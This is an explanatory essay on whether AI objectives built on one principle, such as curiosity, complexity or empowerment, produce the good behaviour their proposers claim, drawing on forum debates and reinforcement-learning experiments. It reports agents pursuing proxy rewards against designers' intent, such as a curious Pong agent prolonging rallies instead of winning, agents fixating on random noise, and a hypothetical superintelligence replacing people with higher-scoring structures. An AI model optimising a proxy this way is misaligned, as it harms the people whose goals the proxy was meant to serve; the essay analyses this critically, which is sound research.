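# Does a single-principle AI objective produce the good behaviour claimed for it?

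## What good behaviour has been claimed for AI objectives built on one principle?

An AI objective is the quantity that developers train or build a system to maximise. Most objectives are narrow, such as a video game score or the share of photographs a program labels correctly. A single-principle objective is one general quantity, such as how much a system learns or how many options it has. Its proposers expect that maximising it will produce many kinds of good behaviour, from scientific discovery to the survival of humanity.

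Machine-learning researchers, writers on online AI safety forums and Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, have all proposed AI objectives built on one principle. Four quantities appear repeatedly in these proposals: curiosity, compression progress, complexity and empowerment. Three of the four have a history in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that is also the source of the basic terms used throughout the discussion.

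### Reinforcement learning in a maze

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. In the case of a robot in a maze, the robot is the agent, which chooses actions, and the maze is its environment. At each step the robot is in some state (here, the square it stands on), takes an action (a move to a neighbouring square) and receives a number called the reward. The designer might set the reward at 1 for stepping onto the exit square and at 0 everywhere else. A policy is a rule for which action the agent takes in each state, such as "turn left at the fountain". The learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the robot collects more reward.

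Designers usually give a reward less weight the later it arrives. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) gives the standard definition, in which each reward is multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 for reaching the exit is worth about 0.35 to a robot that takes ten steps and about 0.12 to one that takes twenty. The shortest way out is therefore the maximum of this objective, meaning the policy or outcome that scores highest, whether or not training finds it. A real robot might settle into the twenty-step route early and never discover the shorter one.

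The robot's reward for reaching the exit is a task reward, which means it depends on success at something the designer wants done. Computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2010 paper *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* gives two other examples, a penalty for bumping into a wall and a bonus for reaching a goal set by a teacher. An intrinsic reward depends instead on the agent's own experience. The robot might get a small reward whenever it steps onto a square it has seldom visited, or whenever something happens that it failed to predict. It can get these rewards even in a maze with no exit.

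### The four quantities

Schmidhuber introduced curiosity to the field in 1990 by giving an agent a learned model of its surroundings and rewarding it in proportion to the model's errors. Under this reward, called prediction-error curiosity, a robot exploring a maze receives more reward in a wing it has never entered than in a corridor it can predict perfectly.

A year later, Schmidhuber began rewarding the agent for improvement in its predictions instead of for the errors themselves, and this change led to the idea of compression progress. He later restated the idea in terms of data storage, most fully in *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008). The agent keeps a record of everything it has observed and looks for shorter ways to encode it. When it finds a regularity that saves space, its reward is the number of bits saved. An agent that sits in the dark gets no reward because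 it soon has nothing left to learn, and an agent watching random noise gets none because noise has no regularity to find. In Schmidhuber's example, a room contains red boxes, which each hold a new pattern that the agent can easily learn, and blue boxes, which hold noise. The agent does best to keep opening red ones.

Complexity has no single inventor and no agreed definition. Its advocates mean, roughly, rich and intricate structure rather than plain repetition or pure noise. One exact version is Charles Bennett's logical depth, the time a computer needs to produce an object from its compressed description. A row of identical digits and a row of random digits are both shallow by this measure. Other advocates talk about the diversity of states in the universe.

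Empowerment measures how much an agent's possible actions can influence its later observations or state. The maze robot has little empowerment in a dead end and more at a junction. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 with living things in mind. They pointed out that sugar gives a bacterium more time and so more places to go, and that money gives a person more options. Researchers have since used empowerment as an intrinsic reward, and Caron and colleagues list it with prediction error and several other such rewards.

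### Who claims what

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber presents one simple principle as an explanation of creativity, covering beauty, curiosity, art, science, music and jokes. He applies it to infants, mathematicians, composers and comedians as well as to machines. On his account, physicists look for laws that shorten the description of what people have observed. Newton's law of gravity did this for falling objects, and Einstein's general relativity then gave a compact account of deviations that Newton's law had left unexplained. He says artists make data with regularities that are new to the observer but learnable. He calls a thing beautiful to an observer who can encode it in few bits, and interesting while the observer is still finding ways to encode it in fewer. So a beautiful thing stops being interesting once the observer has fully learned its pattern. He describes agents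 that run on approximations of this principle as simple artificial scientists or artists.

Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, reported a talk in which Musk said that the safest AI to build would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He argued that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity", and probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system put together. The design magazine Dezeen, relying on a Reuters report, said that Musk offered this curiosity as an alternative to programming an AI with morality.

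Musk gave a longer version of this argument in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe. Musk argued that this requires being curious and continuing to exist, so an AI with that mission would seek to spread intelligence and make it last. He said it would also be curious about where humanity is heading. In his view, eliminating people would free resources for only a tiny number of additional, identical robots, and the AI would lose the information humanity holds and the chance to see how humanity develops. He called these outcomes probabilities, not certainties. He also said he did not expect people to stay in control of anything vastly more intelligent than they are, so their protection would depend on the AI's values.

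The idea that an AI would behave well if its goal were complexity has circulated on AI safety forums for longer. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) described meeting many people who thought one simple goal would make a superintelligence turn out well, with complexity as his main example. When he asked them what would happen to a mother's love for her children, they said the AI would see that the relationship is complicated and so encourage it. Yudkowsky reported these views as a critic, but later authors have defended complexity in their own words.

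The 2014 forum post *Proposal* asked what goal to give an all-powerful machine so that human history would continue. It proposed a formula, based on logical depth, that scores a future highly when the computation in it builds on what humanity has already done. The post claimed that this would prevent the destruction of humanity "without implicating human values", and treated creating a utopia as a separate problem that the formula might not solve.

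Another forum post, *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, claims more broadly that a superintelligence would protect humanity as a source of complexity whatever its final goal. It argues that intelligence consists in compressing the patterns of the world, so an AI needs new patterns to become more intelligent. The AI's own simulations cannot provide them, since they only work out what follows from what it already knows. The universe is mostly empty, and human civilisation is the richest known source of new patterns. Even an AI that cares only about making paperclips, a stock example of a trivial goal, would therefore have reason to keep people alive and to disturb them as little as possible, to avoid spoiling the data. The post treats complexity as a means to any goal rather than the goal itself, but it claims much the same behaviour as Musk does.

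The best-known claim for empowerment is Jacob Cannell's. He argues that an AI needs almost nothing else to be safe if it maximises the empowerment of humans and not its own. People want different things, but more knowledge, health, wealth and freedom of action make nearly all their long-term goals easier to achieve, so an AI could serve them well without a detailed model of what each person values. *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, a reply on the same forum, proposes the diversity of states in the universe as a less harmful thing to maximise. It argues that the universe cannot keep producing new kinds of states without ecosystems, so the AI would have to consider whether each action might destroy more states than it created. The AI would therefore care for ecosystems and have some tolerance for people who choose badly by their own standards, such as someone who gives up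 a career to live alone in the mountains.

### Why one formula appeals

The usual plan for making an advanced AI safe is alignment, the work of getting it to pursue what people want. These proposals respond to the difficulty of writing down what people want. Yudkowsky describes human values as "a thousand shards of desire" that do not derive from one another. A parent's love for a child, for example, is not deduced from some deeper principle. He adds that leaving out a single value could be disastrous even if everything else were right, and gives the example of an AI that provides all that people want except control over their own lives. Even a single value can be hard to define correctly. The reply to Cannell gives the example of happiness, which is very hard to define and where a small mistake in the definition could be catastrophic.

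If one quantity entailed every other value, nobody would have to list those values. Nobody would have to decide whose values to include either, which is part of the appeal of a formula that leaves human values out. Engineers can also try to compute a formula. An agent can measure its own prediction errors or the bits it has saved without a person judging whether it behaved well.

Yudkowsky blamed some of the enthusiasm on his own earlier use of the word "supergoal". He had used it for a goal from which an AI derives its smaller goals, but readers took it to mean a supreme goal from which they could derive all of ethics.

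### An aid to exploration, or the goal of a powerful AI

Most researchers who work with intrinsic rewards have the much smaller ambition of helping an agent learn when its task rarely rewards it. Suppose the maze has ten junctions with three branches each, and the robot earns nothing until it reaches the exit. A robot that guesses at every junction will get the whole sequence right about once in 59,000 attempts. An intrinsic reward gives it rewards to learn from before it first reaches the exit.

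Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compared four intrinsic rewards in small grid worlds. They multiplied three of these rewards by a weight and added each to the task reward, either taking the weight from earlier work or searching for the value that performed best. The simplest of the four gives one divided by the square root of the number of visits to a square, so the agent receives 1 for its first visit, a half for its fourth and a tenth for its hundredth. This reward led to the best exploration when the agent received a simple encoding of the grid, but to much worse exploration when it received colour images. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni treat intrinsic rewards as tools, as do Caron and colleagues, who argue that the bonus should fade to zero as the agent comes to know its environment, because a bonus that persists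 can pull the final policy away from the best one for the task.

Schmidhuber makes a modest claim for his principle as well as the sweeping one. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, he writes that many systems exist to solve problems set by someone else, and that a built-in drive to learn should save computing time where task rewards are rare. He explicitly assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, which sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

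In the ambitious use, the curiosity bonus becomes the whole objective and never fades. The agent is also far more capable than a robot in a maze. The 2014 proposal concerns an omnipotent machine, and Musk told Patel that AI might exceed the sum of all human intelligence within five or six years. Making the bonus the whole objective removes a safeguard. A designer who adds a curiosity bonus to a maze robot can see from the task score when the bonus is making the robot do worse, and can then reduce its weight. An AI whose only objective is curiosity has no separate task score to check, and the more capable it is, the more its behaviour depends on what actually scores highest.

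Someone who predicts that a maximally curious AI would cherish humanity may be right about which behaviour would score highest on curiosity, but the prediction may owe more to their own fondness for people. Experiments raise a similar doubt, since an agent's good behaviour may come from its training environment, the settings its designer chose, or pretraining on a large amount of human writing before it was given the objective. For each of the four quantities, the question is whether maximising it exactly as its proposer states it produces the claimed behaviour, or whether the behaviour has another source.

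## What would show that the objective, and not our own values, predicts the behaviour?

Yudkowsky argues in *Fake Utility Functions* that people who predict good behaviour from a simple goal have usually consulted their own values rather than the goal. Their prediction is a borrowed intuition, meaning it rests on their own values, or on the everyday meaning of the objective's name, instead of on what maximises the stated quantity. The prediction may still be true, but the objective gives no reason to believe it.

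### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument starts from his view that human values do not derive from one another, so a full description of them would be long. He expresses this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. He says that reducing human morality to a simple goal is like compressing a large file to 10 bits. Ten bits have only 1,024 possible settings, so they can pick one file from a list of 1,024 but cannot reproduce an arbitrary large file.

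Yudkowsky also assumes that a superintelligence pursues whatever its goal ranks highest, even if its designers hoped for something else. It would respect a human value only where doing so raised its score, so a simple goal would work only if it happened to favour every important human value. Designers can add a rule to protect each missing value they notice, but Yudkowsky expects them never to finish, because the rules come from their own morality, which the AI lacks. Since he thinks a single missing value can ruin the future, he concludes that simple goals will fail.

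The comparison with file compression overlooks the detail that the world can add to a goal. "Win at chess" is a short goal, but playing chess well is intricate because the rules and the opponent's moves add detail. A short goal could lead to intricate care for people if the people themselves added the detail, which is what Cannell hopes for when he proposes that an AI maximise human empowerment. A goal's shortness therefore doesn't rule out good behaviour, but its proposer still has to show how the goal and the world together lead to that behaviour.

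Yudkowsky describes people who argued that an AI seeking complexity would encourage a mother's love because it is complicated. They did not compare it with the alternatives, and he objected that the AI would keep looking for something more complex. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a family scores 50 for complexity and the best other use of the same matter and energy scores 80. The AI then has a reason to replace the family, even though the family is complex. Whether anything does score higher depends on how one defines complexity.

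Yudkowsky's other test is whether people use the principle to justify their other values, or the reverse. Someone who valued only complexity would say that a mother's love matters because it adds complexity, and that it would matter less if the relationship became simpler. His acquaintances instead recommended complexity because it would lead mothers to love their children, which suggests that they valued the love. He likens this to defending selfishness by pointing out how much good it does for others.

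This second test works well against someone who says that complexity is the only thing worth wanting, but less well against an engineer who openly values the love and proposes complexity only as a means to it. That position is consistent, and whether it is right depends on whether the prediction is correct. The test still shows how the engineer may have reached the prediction. Someone who starts with a list of good things and looks for reasons why the goal would favour each one can find such reasons for almost any goal. Yudkowsky calls the resulting enthusiasm a "happy death spiral", in which people keep crediting an idea with further benefits because they already admire it.

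### Replacing the name with a symbol

Words can mislead in a similar way. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's later explained the phrase as naming something after what you would like the program to do instead of what it does. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes his remedy: rename the program's main loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding.

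McDermott applied the same treatment to programs that stored facts as links between labelled points. One such program might record that happiness is a state of mind by linking HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. As Yudkowsky recounts in *Truly Part of You*, McDermott suggested changing the second label to G1073. The program runs as before, but the statement that happiness is a G1073 no longer looks like knowledge. The reader had been supplying that knowledge from their understanding of English.

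We can do the same with curiosity. If we call it "quantity Q", Musk's argument becomes "an AI that maximises Q would preserve humanity because humanity produces a lot of Q". That sentence cannot persuade anyone until they know what Q is and how much of it other things produce.

Suppose Q is prediction error, measured as the squared difference between the probability the AI gave to an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The best available prediction for a fair coin is one half, so each toss yields 0.25 of Q, however long the AI watches. If a person leaves home by the front door nine mornings in ten, an AI that has learned this habit predicts the front door with probability 0.9 and receives an average of 0.09 of Q per morning, so it gets nearly three times as much Q from a coin toss as from a morning of watching the person.

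People do many other things that an AI could try to predict, so the example of one door does not show how much Q a whole person produces. But coins are small and easy to toss, and an AI maximising Q would compare a person with everything else it could do with the same resources. The everyday word "curious" makes this comparison easy to miss, because nobody would call a person curious for staring at tossed coins. If Q is the number of bits saved by better compression, coin tosses produce none of it, and we would have to make the argument again using something other than coins as the alternative to people. Musk's statement about a "maximally curious" AI does not specify which Q he means.

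Some predictions still follow from the formula after the renaming. For example, a robot maximising prediction error will enter an unfamiliar wing before a corridor it can predict perfectly, provided that nothing else in the maze is harder to predict than the wing.

### Flour beetles and the restraint that biologists expected

Evolutionary biologists once misjudged what a simple criterion would favour. Yudkowsky wrote in *Fake Fake Utility Functions* that this was the strongest such example he knew. His essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) describes biologists before 1966, including Vero Wynne-Edwards and Warder Allee, who believed that predators limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, in *The Return of the Group*, quotes Wynne-Edwards's view that the "central function" of territories in birds and other higher animals is to limit how many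 live in an area.

They had group selection in mind, in which groups that overbreed eat all their food and die out, while restrained groups survive and send out colonists. But a fox that has fewer cubs leaves rabbits for every fox nearby, including the cubs of foxes that did not hold back. Biologists say restraint can spread if what the restrained animal loses in reproduction, divided by what others gain, is less than *r*, which measures how closely related they are, from 0 to 1. If a fox loses one surviving cub through restraint and its neighbours gain four between them, *r* must exceed a quarter.

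Yudkowsky cites a simulation in which unselfishness could survive in theory, but only under narrow conditions. It survived alongside selfishness when it reduced an individual's reproductive success by 3%, groups had 25 members and wholly unselfish groups did twice as well as selfish ones. Doubling either the 3% reduction or the group size let selfishness take over completely.

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade imposed group selection on flour beetles in the laboratory. He repeatedly bred new groups from the most populous groups in one treatment and from the least populous in another. He kept the chosen groups separate between rounds, which lets differences between groups build up over generations (Goodnight, 2005, *Multilevel selection*). After nine rounds, groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles, and groups selected for small size averaged 20 (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues,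 2014, *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*).

According to Yudkowsky, the adult beetles in the small groups ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, instead of laying fewer eggs as a believer in natural restraint might have expected. Goldsby and colleagues confirm that cannibalism was more common where Wade selected for small groups and less common where he selected for large ones. They also point out that a beetle gains an advantage over others in its group by eating their young. Cannibalism therefore helped the individual beetle and met Wade's criterion, while laying fewer eggs would only have met the criterion.

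The two treatments make this good evidence about the criterion itself, because Wade selected the same species for opposite population sizes and the rate of cannibalism depended on which size he selected for. Group selection was also strong enough to work. Goodnight lists a dozen laboratory studies of it and reports that every one produced a significant response, often far larger than intuition based on the classical models would suggest. The beetles do not directly refute Wynne-Edwards, because Wade selected for a small number of adults, whereas Wynne-Edwards imagined nature favouring groups that did not run out of food. Field observation did more to refute him, since predator and prey populations crash all the time, and Goodnight calls the attempt to explain self-regulation by group selection a dismal failure. Wade's experiment does show how easily a person can think of one attractive way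 to meet a criterion and miss an ugly one that meets it more readily.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that elephants, lions and humans do have few young at a time. Yudkowsky explains that a parent can leave more surviving offspring by producing four large eggs than eight small ones. This kind of restraint benefits the parent's own line, so someone who counted it as evidence for group selection would be attributing real behaviour to the wrong cause.

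### What a claim has to specify

To make a claim about an AI objective testable, its proposer has to name four things:

- the objective, as a formula;
- the class of environments in which the claim is supposed to hold;
- the learner, which is the algorithm that adjusts the policy, along with the data and computing time it gets;
- the behaviour, described so that an observer could recognise it without knowing the objective.

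Musk's claim specifies an environment (the actual universe), a learner (a superintelligence) and a behaviour (humanity survives and continues to develop), but it gives the objective only as a word, without a formula. The 2014 forum proposal based on logical depth has a formula. It also assumes an omnipotent machine, so its author can ignore the limits of any particular learner and ask only which future scores highest.

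That makes the forum proposal a claim about the maximum, meaning that in every environment of the named class, every policy that scores highest on the objective shows the behaviour. The claim is false if, in even one such environment, some top-scoring policy lacks the behaviour. A critic can refute it without finding the top-scoring policy, by showing that for any policy with the behaviour, some policy without it scores higher. Ties also count against the claim, because an objective that ranks a good policy and a terrible one equally gives the AI no reason to choose the good one.

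A claim about training is that a particular learner comes to show the behaviour when trained on the objective in a particular environment. Evidence for it comes from repeated training runs, since chance events early in a run can change the result. Wade's result is of this kind if we treat evolution as the learner. It shows what nine rounds of selection produced from his starting beetles, but not whether cannibalism was the best possible way to keep groups small.

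The behaviour that maximises an objective can differ from the behaviour that training produces. A robot that settles into the twenty-step route out of the maze never reaches the maximum of its objective. A robot rewarded for prediction errors, in a maze with a lamp that flickers at random, may get its highest score by watching the lamp forever. If it has not found the lamp by the time training stops, it will have spent the whole run exploring, and its designer may conclude that the objective produces explorers.

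The second case matters more for the ambitious proposals. Experimenters can train only the agents they have, while Musk's proposal and the 2014 proposal concern far more capable agents, which are more likely to find the lamp. Good behaviour in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence about a superintelligence unless there is also an argument that the behaviour persists when the objective is fully maximised.

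### Other sources of the behaviour

Suppose a designer trains a maze robot on prediction-error curiosity alone, and the robot learns to cross the maze without falling into pits. The designer credits curiosity. Each row of the table gives another possible explanation.

| Source of the behaviour | How it could explain the robot's success |
|---|---|
| Everyday meaning of the name | An observer who has heard the reward called "curiosity" describes aimless wandering as careful investigation. |
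| Training environment | Nearly every corridor leads to the far side, so almost any robot that keeps moving gets there. |
| End-of-episode signal | A fall ends the run, and the learner counts no reward after that, so staying out of the pits pays whatever the reward is for. |
| Features | The designer gives the robot a simplified image that leaves out a flickering lamp. |
| Starting beliefs | The robot's model begins with accurate predictions for the near side and poor ones for the far side. |
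| Pretrained model | A language model steers the robot, and its training text included advice on crossing mazes and avoiding pits. |
| Selection after seeing results | The designer trained ten versions and reported the one that crossed. |

The effect of the end-of-episode signal, which marks the end of a run, is easy to overlook because the signal looks like bookkeeping. If the robot gets a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does, and the discount factor is 0.9, a run that never ends is worth 10 and a run that ends after five steps is worth about 4.1. Because falling into a pit ends the run, the robot learns to avoid pits, even though the reward has nothing to do with pits or curiosity.

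A comparison run can separate the effect of the objective from many of these other explanations. The designer keeps the maze, the signal, the image and the starting model the same and changes only the reward. If the robot crosses just as often with a constant reward, curiosity does not explain the crossing. If it crosses only with the curiosity reward, and only when the image leaves out the lamp, the designer has evidence that the reward and the image together produce the crossing. The robot may still be useful, but the result does not support the claim that curiosity is enough.

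Even with comparison runs, a designer can still select favourable results afterwards. If a robot with a worthless setting crosses the maze by chance in one run out of ten, a designer who tries ten such settings once each has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one success. The same problem arises if the designer watches the robot first and only then decides that crossing the maze counts as success. Pre-registration, publishing the predictions and analysis plan before the data exist, lets readers see how many settings and behaviours the designer planned to test.

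### Why every behaviour maximises something

A person can also choose an objective to fit the behaviour after seeing it, because any behaviour maximises some reward. For example, a policy of spinning in a corner or pushing people into pits earns the highest possible score if the reward is 1 whenever the agent follows that policy and 0 otherwise. A constant reward is even less informative. In a maze where runs never end, it gives every policy the same total, so every policy maximises it.

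Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell raised this problem in their 2000 paper *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which is about inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. They noted that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, and they needed further criteria to choose among the many rewards that fit. Since any behaviour maximises some reward, knowing that an agent maximises something doesn't help us predict what it will do next.

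A loosely defined objective has nearly the same weakness. If an AI told to maximise complexity turned a forest into an elaborate crystal, an advocate could reply that the crystal was not complex in the right sense. An exact formula, fixed in advance, rules out that reply, so its predictions can fail. If one short formula correctly predicted many unrelated behaviours that nobody had yet observed, that would therefore be strong evidence for it. Schmidhuber's accounts of art, science and jokes are weaker evidence, because people knew what artists, scientists and comedians do before he explained it by compression progress.

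### Replies from people who take simple values seriously

A reader of *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* defended working backwards from a conclusion, since mathematicians often feel that a result is right and then look for a proof. Yudkowsky partly allows for this in the essay, where he says that a poor source does not make an answer false and that one should still weigh the evidence. But he worries about where the candidate answer comes from. When a question has a vast number of possible answers, most of the work is finding one that deserves attention, and a sense of beauty has no particular connection with what natural selection favours.

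Intuition is still a reasonable way to find a hypothesis about an AI objective. In mathematics, trying to write out the proof usually exposes a mistaken hunch. An argument about a superintelligence has no comparable check unless the objective is exact and someone searches as hard for high-scoring outcomes we would dislike as for ones we would like.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to Yudkowsky's view of human values in the comments on *Fake Utility Functions*. He said that utilitarians who hold that happiness is the only good mean that happiness is what makes a life go well for the person living it, even if that person aims at other things. Ord gave the example of someone whose brain malfunction makes them sincerely try to ruin their own life, which is not good for them even though they value it. So the fact that people have many aims does not show that there are many goods. Yudkowsky answered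 that he would refuse to have his brain rewired to enjoy an illusion of scientific discovery, and that he regarded this as an important moral decision. He saw no reason to accept that happiness alone was good for him.

Ord found the happiness theory plausible, but said he would have strong reservations about building it into an AI, given his uncertainty and the consequences of being wrong. So one can accept his objection about ethics and still want far better evidence before giving a powerful AI a single goal.

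Wei Dai made a related point in the forum post *What's wrong with simplicity of value*. Yudkowsky had argued that evolution left people with many separate drives, so their values must be complex. Dai replied that some of these drives may not be values, only behaviour that people would give up after reflection. For example, the tendency of some people with Tourette syndrome to curse at random is part of how their brains work, but it is hardly one of their values. Dai claimed only that the argument from evolution does not show that human values are complex, and did not claim to have shown that they are simple.

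He also argued that our failure to think of a simple goal that works is weak evidence that none exists, because there are still an enormous number of goals short enough to write by hand. The dispute had turned to an AI that has to make a cheeseburger without wrecking anything else. Another participant thought the AI would need detailed knowledge of what people care about, but Dai suggested a goal that penalises anything of consequence, except a cheeseburger, crossing a boundary around the AI.

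One commenter answered that simple values should be considered unlikely from the start. Human brains hold a lot of accidental detail, and he thought expecting all of it to reduce to a simple rule was like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Another pointed out that even utilitarianism, supposedly among the simplest moral theories, is far from a formula. Its supporters have no formal test for what counts as a pleasure or a pain, and no agreed way to compare infinitely large worlds. Changing one such detail can dramatically change what the theory recommends.

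Dai's argument weakens any claim that all simple objectives must fail. A hundred failed proposals would not prove that the next one will fail. There are so many simple goals that a good one plausibly exists, but for the same reason, a goal chosen for its attractive name is unlikely to be that one. Someone who proposes curiosity or complexity still has to show that maximising it protects people.

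## When curious agents play games well, is curiosity the cause?

Most of the experimental evidence that an agent can do well on curiosity alone comes from video games. In 2018 a group of researchers rewarded agents only for failing to predict what would happen next, not for their score, and many of the agents still learned to play. The researchers found several features of the games that helped explain this, and later experiments that kept the learner the same suggest that curiosity contributed less than the original scores implied.

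### How the reward works

Prediction-error curiosity needs a model that predicts the agent's next observation from the current one and the action the agent takes. Predicting every pixel of an image works badly, so designers usually convert each image into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and have the model predict those. The reward at each step is

*r* = ‖*f*(*x*, *a*) − φ(*x′*)‖²

Here *x* is the current observation, *a* is the action and *x′* is the next observation. φ(*x′*) stands for the features of *x′*, and *f*(*x*, *a*) is the model's prediction of those features. The reward is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual features.

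In Breakout, an Atari game, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the model predicts just two features, the height of the ball and the share of bricks still standing. In one step, the ball crosses empty space. The model predicts a height of 0.50 and the ball reaches 0.52, while the bricks stay at 0.80 as predicted, so the reward is 0.02², or 0.0004. In the next step, the ball hits a brick. The model predicts that the ball will continue to 0.60 and the bricks will stay at 0.80, but the ball bounces back to 0.40 and the bricks fall to 0.78. The reward is 0.2² + 0.02², or 0.0404, about a hundred times as much.

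The model trains on the agent's observations. Once it has learned how balls bounce, it might predict 0.41 and 0.78 for the same event, and the reward drops to 0.0001. To keep getting rewards, the agent has to reach something the model cannot yet predict.

### Fifty-four environments

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this reward in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two tasks with simulated robots, a two-player version of Pong and two 3D mazes. The main game experiments used the score only to measure how well an agent played, not to train it. The agents learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

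The study also compared several kinds of features. Raw pixels did badly everywhere. Features from a neural network with fixed random weights did surprisingly well. Another network learned its features by working out the agent's action from two successive images, so these features tend to describe things the agent can affect. The curious agent outscored an agent pressing buttons at random in 75% of the Atari games with the learned features and in 70% with the random features. For most of the training period, these shares were about 71% and 67%.

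Some of the behaviour was impressive. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated robot with a paddle learned to strike two balls, and a simulated four-legged robot developed something like walking. In two-player Pong, a curious agent controlled both paddles, and its rallies became so long that they broke the Atari emulator, which began cycling through background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions.

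A random agent learns nothing, so it is a weak baseline. Outscoring it shows that training on curiosity had some effect on the score, but not that curiosity in particular was responsible, since another reward might have done as well with the same learner in the same games.

### What the games contributed

In some games, an agent can play well with a much simpler reward than curiosity. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent can get a high score in Breakout if it receives 1 for every step it stays alive and 0 when it dies. The longer the game lasts, the more bricks the ball hits, so an agent that only prolongs the game also collects points. Other researchers have trained agents to survive in games by rewarding them for avoiding surprise, the opposite of curiosity.

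The survival reward works through the end-of-episode signal, just as a constant reward would teach the maze robot to avoid pits. The same signal would help a curious agent. Its reward is a squared error, which is never negative, so a longer game offers more reward, and the agent could learn to stay alive regardless of what its model predicted poorly. Burda and colleagues therefore removed the signal. Their learner counted the rewards that came after a death as well as those before it, so dying was like any other event in the game.

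The agents still avoided dying, because the game sends a dead player back to the beginning. They had seen the opening many times and could predict it well, so it earned them very little reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new stage of a game gives a reward of 0.04 per step, the familiar opening gives 0.001, and getting back takes 200 steps. If we ignore discounting, the agent loses about 7.8 in reward each time it dies. Curiosity does produce the caution here, but only because the restart is boring. If every death led to a level the agent had never seen, the same formula could reward it for dying.

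*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a more recent paper, describes an automated search for the best mixture of four generic intrinsic rewards. The winning mixture helped PPO on the tasks used in the search, and on one further task PPO with the mixture beat PPO trained on the task reward alone. When the agent could also reset the environment, an action the search had never included, learning collapsed and the agent did worse than PPO without the added rewards.

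Game designers also put new things along the path to success. In Breakout, each brick that disappears leaves a more complicated pattern behind, so an agent looking for unpredictable patterns breaks bricks and scores points as a by-product. In Super Mario Bros., new scenery lies further along the level. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers, like architects and gardeners, are good at arranging a sequence of experiences that leads people onwards, which would explain why seeking novelty so often raises the score. They did not test this by building games where novelty leads away from the score, but the explanation fits their results. It also limits how far the result extends, because the world outside games was not designed so that seeking novelty leads to what people want.

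In some of the existing games, curiosity did not lead to a high score. The curious agent did worse than random play in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, and in a few games it seemed almost to minimise its score. Burda and colleagues give two possible reasons: the score may have little to do with exploring, or the agent may explore inefficiently. Ordinary Pong is a clearer case. As training went on, the games became longer while the score stopped rising. The agent was maximising the number of times the ball bounced, because it earned more curiosity reward by keeping a rally going than by winning the point.

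### The noisy television

A model can fail to predict an event because it has not yet learned how something works, or because the event is random and learning would not help. Prediction-error curiosity rewards the agent in both cases. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) traces a well-known failure, the noisy-television problem, to this lack of distinction. A television that shows random images has the same effect as the flickering lamp in the maze. The television may already be on when the agent finds it, or the agent may switch it on by pressing a button.

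Even a perfect model would not solve this problem. Imagine a television screen of 200 pixels, each of which turns black (0) or white (1) at random. Each pixel is like a coin toss, so even the best possible prediction leaves a reward of 0.25 per pixel, or 50 for the whole screen, at every step. A corridor that the model has learned perfectly gives no reward. As the model improves, the reward for everything learnable falls towards zero, and the television becomes the largest remaining source of reward. Burda and colleagues add that a poor model, or an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, can produce the same lasting errors even when the environment is not truly random.

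The researchers tested the idea in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 for reaching it. The agent never found the goal with the task reward alone, but when curiosity was added it usually learned to reach the goal every time. This is one of the clearest benefits of curiosity in the study. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents did eventually reach the goal consistently. These agents still had the task reward as a reason to leave the television, which an agent with curiosity as its whole objective would lack.

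Burda and colleagues did not see this problem in the games, probably because the games contain little randomness. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020), Matusch, Ba and Hafner later examined recordings from three Atari games and Minecraft. In more than 80% of cases, a given image and action had led to only one next image.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) uses a more controlled version of the television experiment. The world is a grid of 900 squares, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half, each square keeps the same pattern, which a model can learn, while in the other half the pattern changes at random on every visit. The agent starts on the border between the halves, and after 35,000 steps the researchers measure how well its model predicts the learnable half.

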